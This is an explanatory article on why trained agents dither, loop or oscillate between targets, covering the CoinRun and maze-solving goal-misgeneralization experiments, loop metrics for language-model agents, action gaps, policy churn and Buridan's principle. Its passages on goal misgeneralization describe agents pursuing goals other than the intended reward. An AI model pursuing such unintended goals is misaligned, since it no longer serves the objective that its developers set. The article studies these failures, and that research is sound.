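# Indecision, dithering and oscillation between competing targets in trained agents

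## What counts as indecision in a trained agent

A trained agent is a robot or program that has learned how to act from experience or examples. It is indecisive when it could reach any of several targets but does not pursue one long enough to arrive, or arrives only after repeatedly turning back. For example, an agent at a fork in a corridor might go a few steps down the left branch, turn back, try the right branch, and return to the fork, although nothing in the corridor has changed.

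*WildOS* (2026) describes a milder case of this in a field trial of a four-legged robot. The robot's goal lay behind a round fence about 50 metres ahead, with a second fence alongside and a narrow corridor between the two. In one of the navigation methods tested, a trained vision network marked promising openings in the camera images, a fixed formula turned the marks into a score for each direction, and the robot followed the highest score. It kept no map of where it had been. The robot set off for the right-hand opening and later switched to the left because the network's marks kept varying. It reached the goal in all three runs, travelling 151 metres on average, compared with 117 for the best method tested, which added a map. Three runs is a small sample, and an overshoot at a later fork accounts for some of the extra distance.

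Such cases occur in agents ranging from small maze solvers to large language models. Some arise in situations unlike the agent's training, and others during training or on ordinary inputs. The behaviour alone is seldom enough to identify the cause.

Many of these agents learned through reinforcement learning. The agent acts, its environment returns a number called the reward, and training adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The result is a policy, a learned rule that gives the agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, in each situation. A memoryless policy uses only the current observation and has no record of what the agent was doing a step earlier. The term "policy" also applies to language models, where it gives probabilities over the next piece of text or the next call to a software tool.

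Many agents also learn a value estimate, a prediction of the reward they will collect from a situation or after an action. In the common "actor-critic" design, the actor is the policy, and the critic supplies the value estimates that training uses to improve the policy. The training distribution is the range of situations the agent meets in training and how often each occurs. An agent is off-distribution when its situation differs systematically from those.

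### A wrong goal, a lost skill, and neither

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) distinguished two ways an agent can fail off-distribution. In goal misgeneralization, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. In what they call "capability generalization failure", the agent's skills do not carry over, and it does not competently pursue any goal.

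Their example of a clear-cut wrong goal comes from CoinRun, an arcade-style video game. The character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which brings the only reward, worth 10. During training, the coin was always at the far right end, next to a wall. When the experimenters then moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as well as before. Moving right and getting the coin had earned the same reward on every training level, so training did not favor learning to get the coin over learning to move right. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

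Langosco and colleagues also use the same game to illustrate lost capability. In their slides on the work, they altered the contrast of the image the agent receives, so that its observations no longer looked like anything from training. In the paper, they take it as a sign of capability failure when the character dies or gets stuck, and so reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level.

These systems are small and now dated. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that many examples of goal misgeneralization depend on very simple systems. It cites another of the 2022 experiments, in which the agent hoarded keys although it was rewarded only for opening chests, and points out that any current language model can explain why that is a mistake. This objection bears on whether such examples foretell catastrophe, but it doesn't affect the distinction between goals and capabilities.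 A model that can explain a mistake may also still make it.

An agent might avoid every obstacle but walk towards one target, then turn and walk towards another, and keep alternating until time runs out. This is hard to call goal misgeneralization, because that requires a goal that the whole path serves, and the agent abandons each target in turn. We could invent a goal such as "stay near the fork", but a goal made up to fit one path is little help in predicting the next. Loss of capability is also a poor explanation, because the agent moves competently towards each target and would presumably walk straight to either one if the other were removed.

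If commitment counts as part of competence, the undecided agent is simply incapable. This groups an agent that solves either half of the maze perfectly with one that cannot make out the walls, though the two need quite different repairs. The classification is still defensible, since sticking to a target can be seen as a capability that the undecided agent lacks. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives some support for this broad reading. It restates the 2022 pair as the validity of an agent's targets and its competence in reaching them, and adds that the two overlap, because an agent can only judge a proposed target if it already understands whether and how it could get there.

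### What an observer can count

An agent's internal hesitation is hard or impossible to observe, so the working definitions rest on behaviour. A decision point is a place or moment where the routes to two targets, or two plans, diverge. Hovering means staying near a decision point, or between targets, without reaching either. Oscillation is repeated switching between two targets, plans or answers. Looping is repeating the same action in the same situation and getting the same result.

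Counting switches requires knowing which target the agent is heading for. In *Intention beyond desire*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) inferred this from the moves of people steering a character across a grid to either of two equally good restaurants. They recorded the first step that took the character towards one restaurant and away from the other. The number of steps up to that point measures the time to commit, and a run contains a switch if the character finishes at the restaurant it had moved away from.

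Switching targets is not always a fault. At that first revealing step, the experimenters once pushed the character back so that the other restaurant became the nearer one. A reward-maximising planner abandoned its original target in all 50 simulated runs, which was the efficient response, but 35 of the 50 people kept theirs. Commitment therefore has to mean staying with a target or plan until the agent reaches it or new evidence counts against it. A count of switches also needs a baseline. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) scores persistence so that an optimal agent gets zero. A model named Centaur scored below zero because it switched more often than the task required. GPT-5 persisted too long, more so than people did, and completed fewer goals on average as a result.

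Needless switching wastes time because the agent has to start again whenever it changes goals. Rohlfshagen and Bryson (2010), in *Improved Animal-Like Maintenance of Homeostatic Goals via Flexible Latching*, worked with simulated animals whose priorities they had coded by hand. An animal that keeps switching between food and drink spends its time locating and approaching them, and little of it eating or drinking. They measured efficiency as the ratio between these two kinds of activity, and called rapid switching between goals "dithering".

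"Dithering" has a different meaning in reinforcement learning, where it refers to taking some actions at random in order to explore. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) uses the word this way, and *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) calls dithering the field's most widely used exploration method. In the "ε-greedy" version, the agent acts at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action it currently rates best. In *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020) tried to reduce this kind of dithering by repeating each random action for a random length of time. Designers add this randomness on purpose and can turn it off by setting ε to zero, so an agent that still wavers at that setting is not dithering in this sense.

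The navigation system in *ProCompNav* (2026) computes a score that can be used to measure hovering. The software keeps running averages of the robot's position and of its squared distance from that average position. The score is exp(−d²/s), where d is the robot's current distance from the average position and s is the running average of squared distances. It approaches 1 when the robot stays close to where it has recently been. If the score is 0.9 or above for five consecutive steps while the robot is meant to be heading somewhere new, the system changes the destination. Oscillation needs a separate count because, once the averages settle, a robot that flips between two points on every step has d² equal to s and scores about 0.37, the same as a robot walking in a straight line at a steady pace.

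Tracking revisited states comes closer to catching both, provided that not every return counts as a failure. *TIDE* (2026), a set of diagnostics for language-model agents, defines a cycle as a return to an earlier state and a loop as an immediate repeat of the same cycle. Its Loop Ratio is the share of all actions that fall inside these repeats. The ratio leaves out the first return, which may be a sensible retreat from a dead end. In the FrozenLake environment, the Loop Ratio was 32.0% for the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 0.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the easy tasks of *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), which tests planning over a large graph of real-world knowledge, Gemini 3 Pro looped in 13% of tasks but had a recovery rate of 62%.

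Even "the same action in the same state" needs careful definition. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts pairs of state and action, because repeating an action can be useful once the state has changed. It leaves the step number and the growing history out of the state, since those change even in a loop. Thresholds also differ. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) classifies a run as looping if it contains one repeated tool call that returns an observation already seen. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) requires three or more identical calls in a row and ignores what they return, so rates from the two works are not comparable. *Improving Methodologies* also counts stagnant reasoning, where consecutive reasoning steps overlap in wording by more than 75%. In one model, 55.3% of samples showed stagnant reasoning and 28.9% showed repeated calls. In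 another, the figures were 3.6% and 12.4%, so a model can evidently repeat its actions without repeating its stated reasoning.

An agent can loop without having two targets. *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) catalogues faults of this kind in a grid-navigation planner that was built by hand, not trained. In one example, each square has a "fear" value, and the agent always steps to the neighbouring square with the lowest value. Square A has the value 0.1, and its neighbours have 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, so the agent steps to the 0.3 square, B. B's neighbours have 0.4, 0.4 and, back at A, 0.1, so the agent returns to A and repeats the two moves forever. To an observer this looks like dithering at a fork, but the rule involves no second destination and no randomness. A small penalty for undoing the last move ends the loop.

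The remaining measure compares the agent's path length with the shortest path. The standard score for this in navigation research is success weighted by path length, which *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) recommended as the field's primary measure. If the shortest path has length ℓ and the agent travels p, a successful run scores ℓ/max(p, ℓ) and a failed run scores 0, and the scores are averaged over all runs. This is a problem for studying indecision because the average combines detours and failures in one number. In an example repeated in *SmallPlan* (2025), an agent that always arrives but takes twice the shortest path scores 0.5, and so does one that takes the shortest path half the time and fails the other half. An agent that wavers until time runs out also gets the same zero as one that walks into a wall. The plain ratio p/ℓ, reported for each run with failures kept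 separate, is more informative.

*A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) defines an "oracle" success rate, which counts a run as successful if the agent comes within a set distance of the goal at any moment, whereas ordinary success requires it to stop there. A large gap between the two rates shows that an agent often reaches the target and then leaves.

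### What could be behind it

Most cases have three possible explanations. The first is competing influences, where the agent has learned separate tendencies that push it towards different targets at the same time, as in a maze-solving network attracted to both a piece of cheese and a corner. The second is a value tie, where the agent's value estimates for two options are equal, or differ by less than the error in the estimates, so tiny changes switch its choice back and forth. The third is control failure, where the agent cannot carry out any choice steadily because of noise, missing memory or errors in the policy.

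A tie and a control failure can occur together. *ApexNav* (2025) warns that a robot that always heads for the highest-scored destination may oscillate and backtrack, especially when the scores are similar, which is effectively a tie. The robot between the fences had fluctuating scores of this kind and no map of the options it had put off, so a tie and a control failure are both possible explanations for its behavior.

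An agent can also learn two different targets without wavering between them, because competing influences produce indecision only if both affect its actions. Langosco and colleagues let the CoinRun character pass through the wall at the end of the level. The critic's value estimates were highest just in front of the wall, where the coin had usually been, but the actor kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times. The critic and the actor had learned different targets, but the character did not hesitate because only the actor chooses the moves.

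An agent may also hold off because the extra time improves what it does next, which is useful deliberation. In the restaurant game, Cheng and colleagues found that people who revealed their destination later were also more likely to stick to it, with the odds of keeping it rising by about a fifth for each additional step. A long time to commit may therefore be useful, so one has to check whether the agent does better because of it before calling it a defect.

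The other is a fault in the software around a model. A language-model agent depends on a program that passes it observations, runs its tool calls and, on long jobs, condenses older steps into a summary so that the record fits the model's input limit. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of this summarizing on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It looped in 29.0% of tasks with the full record and in 57.3% with summaries. When they deleted only the record of the latest completed call from a set of histories, the model repeated that call in 48.8% of samples, compared with 3.3% when the record was in place. The model was the same throughout, so the extra loops came from changes to its input, but the loops that occurred with the full record need another explanation.

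## An agent between two equal rewards

This example uses a corridor of eleven squares, numbered 0 to 10, with a reward of 1 at each end. An agent starts on square 5, moves one square left or right at every step, and finishes when it reaches either end. Because the corridor is fully specified, we can calculate how long different agents would take to finish and which would dither.

Reinforcement-learning agents usually value a later reward less than an earlier one. They multiply the reward by a number below 1, called the discount, once for every step needed to reach it. With a discount of 0.9, a reward of 1 that lies d steps away is worth 0.9^d now. From square 5, each end is worth 0.9^5, or about 0.590, so the two ends have exactly the same value.

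The first step breaks the tie. If the agent goes left to square 4, the left end is four steps away and worth 0.656, while the right end is six steps away and worth 0.531. On square 3 the values are 0.729 and 0.478. A planner that calculates these values exactly keeps going left and reaches the end five steps after leaving square 5. It doesn't have to remember that it chose left, because each step left makes the left end worth more and the right end worth less. Tossing a coin to break the tie on square 5 works as well as following a rule such as "go left if equal".

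Two equally attractive goals therefore do not cause dithering by themselves. An agent that wavers between them must differ from the exact planner in some way.

The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the next best in a given situation. On square 5 it is zero. On square 4, going left is worth 0.656 and going right is worth 0.9^6, or 0.531, because going right takes the agent to square 5, still five steps from either end. The gap is 0.125. In general, if the discount is γ and the nearer end is d steps away, stepping away from it adds two steps to the journey, so the gap is γ^d(1 − γ²).

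### Pulls that ignore distance, and pulls that fade

Suppose training has left an agent with two separate tendencies, one towards each end, and both are equally strong on every square. The policy combines them into action probabilities, so the agent is equally likely to go left or right wherever it stands. A step to the left doesn't make another step left more likely, so the agent follows a random walk.

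Let T(x) be the average number of steps the agent needs to reach a reward from square x. It takes one step and then continues from one of the two neighbouring squares with equal probability, so T(x) = 1 + ½T(x − 1) + ½T(x + 1), with T(0) = T(10) = 0. The solution is T(x) = x(10 − x). From square 5, the agent therefore takes 25 steps on average, compared with 5 if it walked straight to either reward, and it reverses direction 12 times on average.

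Random choice alone accounts for little of this delay. Another agent might also pick its steps at random, but with probabilities that depend on the discounted values. A common formula gives the better action the probability 1/(1 + e^(−g/τ)), where g is the action gap and τ is the temperature, which sets how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0.1, this agent moves towards the nearer end 78% of the time from square 4 and 85% from square 1. It needs 7.3 steps on average, while the blended agent takes much longer because its pulls do not depend on distance.

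A pull may also fade as the agent gets closer to its target. A vision network could learn such a pull by accident, for example if it recognised a target well from afar but poorly up close. In a simple version, the agent goes left from square x with probability x/10, so it moves back towards the middle 60% of the time from square 4 and 90% of the time from square 1. Square 5 is now a stable point, since the agent tends to return to it from either side, and the agent takes 584 steps on average to reach an end. If it always followed the stronger pull instead of choosing at random, it would keep stepping off square 5 and straight back, and would never reach an end.

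Doubling the length of the corridor separates these agents further. These are the average numbers of steps from the middle:

| How the agent chooses its step | Squares 0 to 10 | Squares 0 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 5 | 10 |
| At random, weighted by discounted value (temperature 0.1) | 7.3 | 18.5 |
| Two constant, equal pulls | 25 | 100 |
| Two pulls that fade near their targets | 584 | about 556,000 |

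A slightly larger reward at one end would break the exact planner's tie, but making one of the fading pulls 5% stronger would only move the balance point from 5 to about 4.9.

The psychologist Neal Miller studied a related conflict in the 1940s, in which a single target both attracts and repels. *Cognitive models facilitate real-time inference of latent motives* uses Miller's theory to model how people move around other players in a control task, and illustrates it with a campfire, which gives warmth from a distance but burns anyone who gets too close. The urges to approach and to avoid both grow as the distance shrinks, but avoidance usually grows faster. Suppose the approach tendency has strength 10 − d at distance d, and the avoidance tendency has strength 16 − 3d. Approach is stronger at distance 4 (6 to 4), avoidance is stronger at distance 2 (10 to 8), and the two balance at distance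 3. Movement then often oscillates around the balance point or gradually settles there.

In the corridor with fading pulls, removing one target would let the agent walk to the other. An agent hovering near a campfire would keep hovering, because the fire causes both its tendency to approach and its tendency to retreat.

Hovering can also be optimal. If each end of the corridor held a penalty of 1 and the agent could keep moving forever, its best policy would be to avoid both ends. An observer who mistook the ends for rewards would call its pacing indecision.

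### Arrows that face each other

A trained agent can get stuck without any randomness or rival goals, like the hand-built planner that stepped back and forth between two low-"fear" squares. A deterministic, memoryless policy assigns each square an arrow, which the agent follows whenever it stands there. The exact planner's arrows point left on squares 1 to 4 and right on squares 6 to 9. Suppose a trained policy has one arrow wrong and points right on square 3. An agent that sets off to the left reaches square 4, then moves back and forth between squares 3 and 4 forever. The same thing would happen if the left end held the only reward.

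Near the middle, it can take two errors to trap an agent. In a corridor numbered 0 to 11, the correct move is left from square 5 and right from square 6. If the policy instead moves right from 5 and left from 6, an agent that starts on either square gets stuck moving back and forth between them. If the policy makes only one of these errors, an agent that starts on the affected square crosses the middle and reaches the farther end.

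If the policy is deterministic and memoryless, and the environment is deterministic and doesn't change, an agent that returns to an earlier state must repeat the same loop forever, because the same state always leads to the same action and the same result. If an agent turns back three times and then reaches a reward, something else must have varied, such as a random choice, some memory, the surroundings or the policy itself. Robots seldom meet the conditions for a permanent loop, since a camera hardly ever produces exactly the same image twice.

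A little randomness lets the agent escape. If it takes a random action 10% of the time, it has a 5% chance of going left on each visit to the faulty square 3, so it will usually get out after a few dozen steps.

### When the action gap is smaller than the error

An agent is most likely to choose the wrong direction where the action gap, the difference in value between its two moves, is small. Ordinary settings can make this gap very small. In a corridor numbered 0 to 102, with a reward of 1 at each end and a discount of 0.99, an agent on square 50 is 50 steps from the left reward and 52 from the right. Going left is worth 0.99^50, or 0.605, and going right is worth 0.99^52, or 0.593, so the gap is only about 0.012.

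If each of the two value estimates has its own normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.01 (less than 2% of the value), the agent will rate the wrong direction higher about 20% of the time on square 50. On square 4 of the short corridor, where the gap is 0.125, errors of this size would almost never change its choice. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) points out that, in general, errors can average out to zero and still make the choice of action unstable, because the agent takes whichever noisy estimate is highest. This instability can also slow learning, since an agent that learns from its own experience collects poorer data when it acts on the wrong estimate.

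What the agent does next depends on whether the errors stay fixed. If it draws new errors at every step, for example from sensor noise, it corrects most of its wrong steps and arrives after about 70 steps instead of 50. In a frozen network with noiseless input, the error on each square never changes, so the agent always moves in the same direction from that square. If the errors on different squares were independent, fewer than one in a thousand such agents would reach either end, and the rest would get stuck moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares. Errors on neighbouring squares are usually more alike than that, so wrong moves tend to occur in blocks of squares and there are fewer traps. But one block can be enough to trap the agent at its edge.

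The action gap can understate the loss from a wrong policy. The agent loses 0.012 if it steps the wrong way once and then acts correctly. If it makes the same mistake every time it stands on that square, it never reaches either reward and loses the whole 0.605, about fifty times as much.

*Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this problem with an agent that has an endless supply of cake. At each step the agent either abstains, which gives no reward and changes nothing, or eats cake, which gives a reward of 1 but has a 50% chance of sending it to a permanently bad state. That state is bad enough that the risk lowers the expected return by 1 + ε, where ε is a small positive number. Eating once and then always abstaining is therefore worth −ε, while never eating is worth 0, so the action gap is ε. If an estimate is off by ε, the agent may eat cake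 at every opportunity. That policy is worth −ε/(1 − γ/2), which is nearly twice as bad as eating once when the discount γ is close to 1.

Their first remedy was to change the rule that computes the values. The standard rule adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the best next action. Their rule assumes instead that if an action leaves the agent in the same state, the agent will take that action again. This makes eating cake worth −ε/(1 − γ/2), which widens the gap. They proved that the best policy stays the same.

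The rule wouldn't help in the corridor, where every move changes the square. One option there is a version of "advantage learning", a method from the 1990s. At each update, it lowers the value of every inferior action by a fraction α of the current gap between that action's value and the best one's. In an exact calculation, the gap ends up 1/(1 − α) times as large, so an α of 0.9 would widen a gap of 0.012 to 0.12. This makes the choice steadier only if the errors don't grow in proportion.

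Smaller time steps also shrink the gap. If the agent in the short corridor moved a tenth of a square at a time, the gap on square 4 would fall from 0.125 to 0.014. This assumes the discount is adjusted so that crossing a whole square reduces the reward's value by the same factor as before. Simulated vehicles and video games often use time steps this small.

Bellemare and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated bicycle, which an agent must balance and ride to a goal one kilometre away. Each step lasts a hundredth of a second, and a successful ride usually takes at least 50,000 steps. They stored values on a coarse grid and estimated the values in between. One grid cell covered 36 degrees of the bicycle's direction relative to the goal, while a single step typically changed that direction by less than 0.18 degrees. In the early rounds of calculation, the standard rule produced policies that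 circled the goal forever, while a version of their new rule, adapted to the grid, quickly produced policies that reached it. The bicycle had only one destination, so competition between two can't have caused the circling. The circling also occurred on the same task for which they had computed the values.

They also tested gap-widening on Atari video games with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of each available action. Advantage learning scored significantly better than the ordinary DQN on 37 of 60 games and worse on one. Another variant that favours repeating the previous action was better on 35 and worse on one. In a sample episode of *Space Invaders*, both methods produced much larger action gaps than the ordinary DQN. Both methods also gave lower and more realistic value estimates, so steadier choices are only one possible reason for the higher scores,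 and nobody counted how often the agents changed direction.

Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*, cite an earlier measurement from the game *Seaquest*, in which a trained agent's average action value was 15 and its average action gap only 0.04. Such a network mostly has to represent the value that all the actions in a state share, rather than the differences between them. The researchers added a final layer that builds this shared value from the average of the network's outputs. If the layer triples the average, outputs of 3 and 1 become action values of 7 and 5, so the average rises from 2 to 6 and the difference stays at 2. The network can then learn smaller numbers and use more of its capacity for the differences between actions.

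Across 57 Atari games, the layer brought DQN to its previous best overall score within 40% of the usual training time. It also increased the action gap, relative to the average value, in a large majority of games. Nagarajan and colleagues say they can't yet explain how the layer affects the gap. As in the 2015 experiments, higher scores are weak evidence about dithering.

### Preferences that change during training

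A network's value estimates also change during learning, and when the gaps between them are small, its preferred action can change too. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens by comparing copies of an agent's network one training update apart. On Atari games, the highest-valued action differed in about 9% of states for one common type of agent and 6% for another. When they asked more than 50 researchers how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of states, the median guess was 1,000, but the true figure was about one. Over a full training run of ten million updates, the preferred action in an average state changes about a million times.

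Small action gaps explain part of this churn. When Schaul and colleagues switched to advantage learning, the gaps grew and the churn fell substantially. They also ruled out several other explanations. Churn stayed high when they fixed the training data, and when they replaced the moving learning targets with the returns the agent had collected. Most of the changes were between actions that weren't interchangeable. Churn dropped sharply only when they froze the deeper layers of the network and trained only a linear final stage. They concluded that churn requires both noisy updates and a deep network, in which correcting the values for one state also shifts the values for all the others.

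Many of the changes do no harm. In *Pong*, the agent's preferred action still changed in about 5% of states at every update after it had stopped improving and was playing about as well as possible. A character that has to go up and left can do so in either order, and its controls may have no effect while it is falling. The corridor has one square like this, square 5, where the arrow can flip at every update without harming the agent. A flip on square 4 sends the agent back.

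Churn occurs on familiar inputs and only during training, so it can't make a frozen agent waver. Even during training it differs from step-by-step dithering. One of the agents updated its network once every 16 frames of play, and Atari agents typically choose an action every four frames, so about four consecutive choices would come from the same network. Schaul and colleagues expect this to produce more sustained behaviour than random actions do, and they found that churn helps agents explore. Agents often learned well with no deliberate randomness after the start of training, but in most games performance collapsed when the researchers also removed most of the churn from the agents' behaviour by letting an older copy of the network choose the actions.

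Reducing churn can nevertheless improve learning. In *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, Tang and Berseth (2024) argue that errors build up because a shift in the value estimates alters which actions look best, and the altered policy then changes the values that the next update learns from. They added a penalty for changing the network's outputs on examples outside the current training batch, which reduced churn and usually raised scores. With a network four times the usual width, the penalty raised a simulated four-legged walker's score from about 3,000 points to 4,900.

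The two findings are compatible, because agents seem to need far less churn than they have. In many games, Schaul and colleagues kept most of the exploration benefit while refreshing the copy of the network that chose actions only about once every 1,000 updates.

### Chess engines in won positions

In some systems the near-tie comes from the objective itself. Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that chooses moves by search, using a neural network's estimates of the game's likely result. The network learned mainly from games against itself. A win counts the same however long it takes, as in a corridor with a discount of 1, where a reward is worth 1 from every square and the action gap is zero everywhere. An agent in that corridor can walk away from the reward without reducing its expected return, as long as it can still come back.

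Users reported that Leela played aimlessly in winning positions. In the forum thread *Leela endgame training?*, one user wrote that a recent network wandered in a basic queen ending and took as long as possible to win. The user also suspected a fault in Leela's connection to its tables of solved endings, which would make this a control failure. In another thread, *Endgame analysis*, a user reported that when Leela had many ways to win, it didn't look for the best one and could throw the win away. Both reports are anecdotes, and neither includes a count of games.

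Lc0's developers called the problem "shuffling". In May 2020, they released version 0.25, which added support for a "moves left head", an extra network output that predicts how much longer the game will last (Lc0, 2020). The search could then prefer the shorter of two winning routes. The developers also planned to use the prediction when generating training games, so that later networks would learn not to shuffle even without it. They presented both benefits as hopes, since the first networks with this output were still in training. Haque and colleagues (2021), in a study of Leela's endgames, list the output among the program's additions to the AlphaZero design.

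The remedy fits the diagnosis of a tie because it adds a second criterion for choosing between moves that score the same, without changing the program's estimate of who will win. In the undiscounted corridor, a penalty of 0.01 per step would have the same effect, because a step in the wrong direction would then reduce the total reward by 0.02. Shuffling doesn't depend on unfamiliar positions either, since it follows from how the program scores a win. A language model choosing between two equally promising lines of reasoning could be in a similar situation if nothing rewards it for finishing sooner.

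### Buridan's ass

The corridor resembles the much older problem of Buridan's ass, named after the fourteenth-century French philosopher Jean Buridan. A hungry ass stands exactly midway between two identical bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either one. A commenter on the blog post *Buridan's ass and the psychological origins of objective probability* points out that this contains two separate problems. The first is how to choose between perfectly symmetrical options, which a coin toss solves. The second is whether the ass can always finish choosing before a deadline.

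In *Buridan's Principle* (1984), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport argued that if a choice between separate options depends on an input that varies continuously, no fixed time limit is long enough to guarantee a decision for every input.

In the proof, the bales are at positions 0 and 1, the ass starts at a position x from 0 to 1, and A_t(x) is its position after time t. The ass stays at a bale once it reaches it, so A_t(0) = 0 and A_t(1) = 1. If A_t(x) changes continuously with x, it can't jump from 0 to 1 as x increases. So however large t is, there is a range of starting positions from which the ass is at neither bale at time t.

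Lamport's argument depends mainly on continuity, meaning that a small enough change in the ass's starting position makes only a small change in where it is at time t. The starting position must also be able to take every value between two extremes, and those extremes must lead to different choices. Lamport makes no assumption about how the ass decides, so a cleverer decision procedure would not avoid the problem. A rule such as "if you can't decide, go left" only creates a new borderline between being able to decide and not. Lamport also rejects the objection that random jolts would always tip the ass one way or the other. Jolts make it impossible to balance a ball on a knife edge on purpose, but if the ball lands at a random position, they are as likely to keep it on the edge as to knock it off.

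The principle rules out a guaranteed deadline without implying that long delays are common. Suppose the ass's distance from the midpoint doubles every second until it reaches a bale. An ass still undecided after t seconds must have started within a central strip covering a fraction 2^(−t) of the space between the bales. After 20 seconds, this is about one starting position in a million. The strip never vanishes, so the delay has no upper limit, but a random start will almost never lead to a long one.

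Computer hardware behaves similarly. An arbiter is a circuit that determines, for instance, whether a signal from another device arrived before or after a certain moment. If the signal arrives at the wrong time, the circuit can output a voltage halfway between 0 and 1. Lamport notes that with proper design the chance that the arbiter is still undecided falls exponentially with time, so engineers make the risk negligible by allowing a little longer. A test circuit that searches for the worst moments can still make an arbiter that normally decides within a microsecond hang for milliseconds.

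The same effect may occur in people. In a note on *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport recalls a psychology paper on how long people take to choose between two nearly equal alternatives. Its formula gave an infinite time for an exact tie and fitted the data perfectly, but the curve drawn through the data stayed finite, and the paper never mentioned the difference.

The principle applies less widely to trained agents than the story of the ass suggests. It doesn't apply when the agent chooses a step in the corridor, because the agent can only be on one of eleven squares. A program that compares two stored numbers also finishes in a fixed time, however close they are. Lamport says the difficulty arises when a computer takes input from the outside world, for example when it turns a continuous video signal into digits. A robot's position also varies continuously, so if its movement meets the continuity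 condition, then for any deadline we choose, some starting positions will leave it still between two targets.

The proof also doesn't imply that an undecided agent will go back and forth; the ball on the knife edge, for example, stays where it is. Lamport expects a driver who can't decide whether to cross ahead of a train to switch between brake and accelerator, perhaps several times, but this describes people and doesn't follow from the theorem. If a robot turns back repeatedly from many different starting positions, a fading pull, a pair of facing arrows or an action gap smaller than its errors is a more likely explanation than a rare unlucky start.

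## The maze-solving network drawn to both cheese and corner

One of the best-documented agents with two learned targets is a small network that steers a mouse through mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained both this network and the CoinRun character for their 2022 paper. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner, and reaching the cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the run. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues later studied where the mouse goes when the cheese is in unfamiliar places, and which signals inside the network cause it to go there, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023).

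Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 versions of the network, which differed in how widely the cheese's position varied during training. In the first, the cheese was always on the top-right square. When they put it elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner, a clear case of goal misgeneralization. Mini and colleagues chose the fifth version, where the cheese could be on any open square in the top-right 5×5 region, so going to the corner was no longer enough to earn the reward. Heading up and right helped, and so did turning towards the cheese once it was near. These two behaviours rarely conflicted in training, because the paths to the cheese and the corner almost always split inside the region.

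The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. It trained on 100,000 generated mazes for 200 million steps, until the mouse reached the cheese in nearly every run. The network has no memory of earlier steps. At each step it receives a 64×64 colour image of the whole maze and gives probabilities for five actions: up, down, left, right and staying put. The mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares and contain no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares.

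In the test, the cheese could be anywhere, so most mazes were off-distribution. The mouse went to the cheese in some mazes, went towards the top right in others, and reached neither in a few.

### Forks and arrows

The researchers use the term "decision square" for the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Some mazes have no decision square because the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so the researchers can't use them to tell which target the network favors.

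The researchers mapped the mouse's behaviour across a whole maze by placing it on each open square in turn, running the network once, and drawing an arrow on that square. The arrow's horizontal part is the probability of moving right minus the probability of moving left, and its vertical part is the probability of moving up minus the probability of moving down. If the network gives 0.7 to right, 0.1 to left, 0.03 to up, 0.07 to down and 0.1 to staying put, the arrow points 0.6 to the right and 0.04 down. A very short arrow can mean either that the mouse is likely to stay put or that opposite moves are about equally likely.

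In the caption to one of these plots, the researchers wrote that the mouse seems "torn" between the cheese and the right side of the maze. "Torn" describes the plot's map of arrows, which can be split between two targets without making the mouse hesitate. If the arrows on one group of squares all lead to the cheese and those on another group all lead right, the mouse walks steadily to whichever target the arrows from its starting square lead to. Dithering would require some other feature, such as a long stretch of very short arrows or two neighbouring squares whose arrows point at each other.

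### Predicting where the mouse goes

Mini and colleagues tested whether the layout of a maze predicts the mouse's destination. They generated 10,000 mazes and ran the mouse once in each. After discarding mazes with no decision square and those with cheese in the training region, they had 5,239 runs. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, which is therefore the accuracy of always guessing "cheese".

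They then used logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from measurements, and tested it on runs they had held back. Three of the 11 measurements they tried kept a consistent effect when combined with the others. Predictions using these three were right 82.4% of the time.

| Distance measured | Accuracy using it alone | Accuracy using only the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from cheese to top-right square | 77.3% | 75.9% |
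| Steps from decision square to cheese | 75.4% | 81.9% |
| Straight line from decision square to cheese | 76.1% | 81.7% |

The mouse became less likely to reach the cheese as any of these distances grew, so the choice depends on the maze. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because the program samples each action from the network's probabilities, so the same maze can end differently on another run.

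The two straight-line distances would not influence an agent that maximised reward, because only the cheese brings a reward and the agent would go to it every time. If the agent had also come to value the corner, with a fixed value for each target and a discount for delay, its choice would depend on how many steps away each target was, not on straight lines through walls. Yet the straight-line distance from cheese to corner was the most useful of the three measurements. The number of steps between the same two squares predicted the outcome less well, with 73.2% accuracy. In one maze, the mouse makes a detour of four squares for cheese on the right-hand side, but in another it won't go two squares out of its way for cheese near its starting point.

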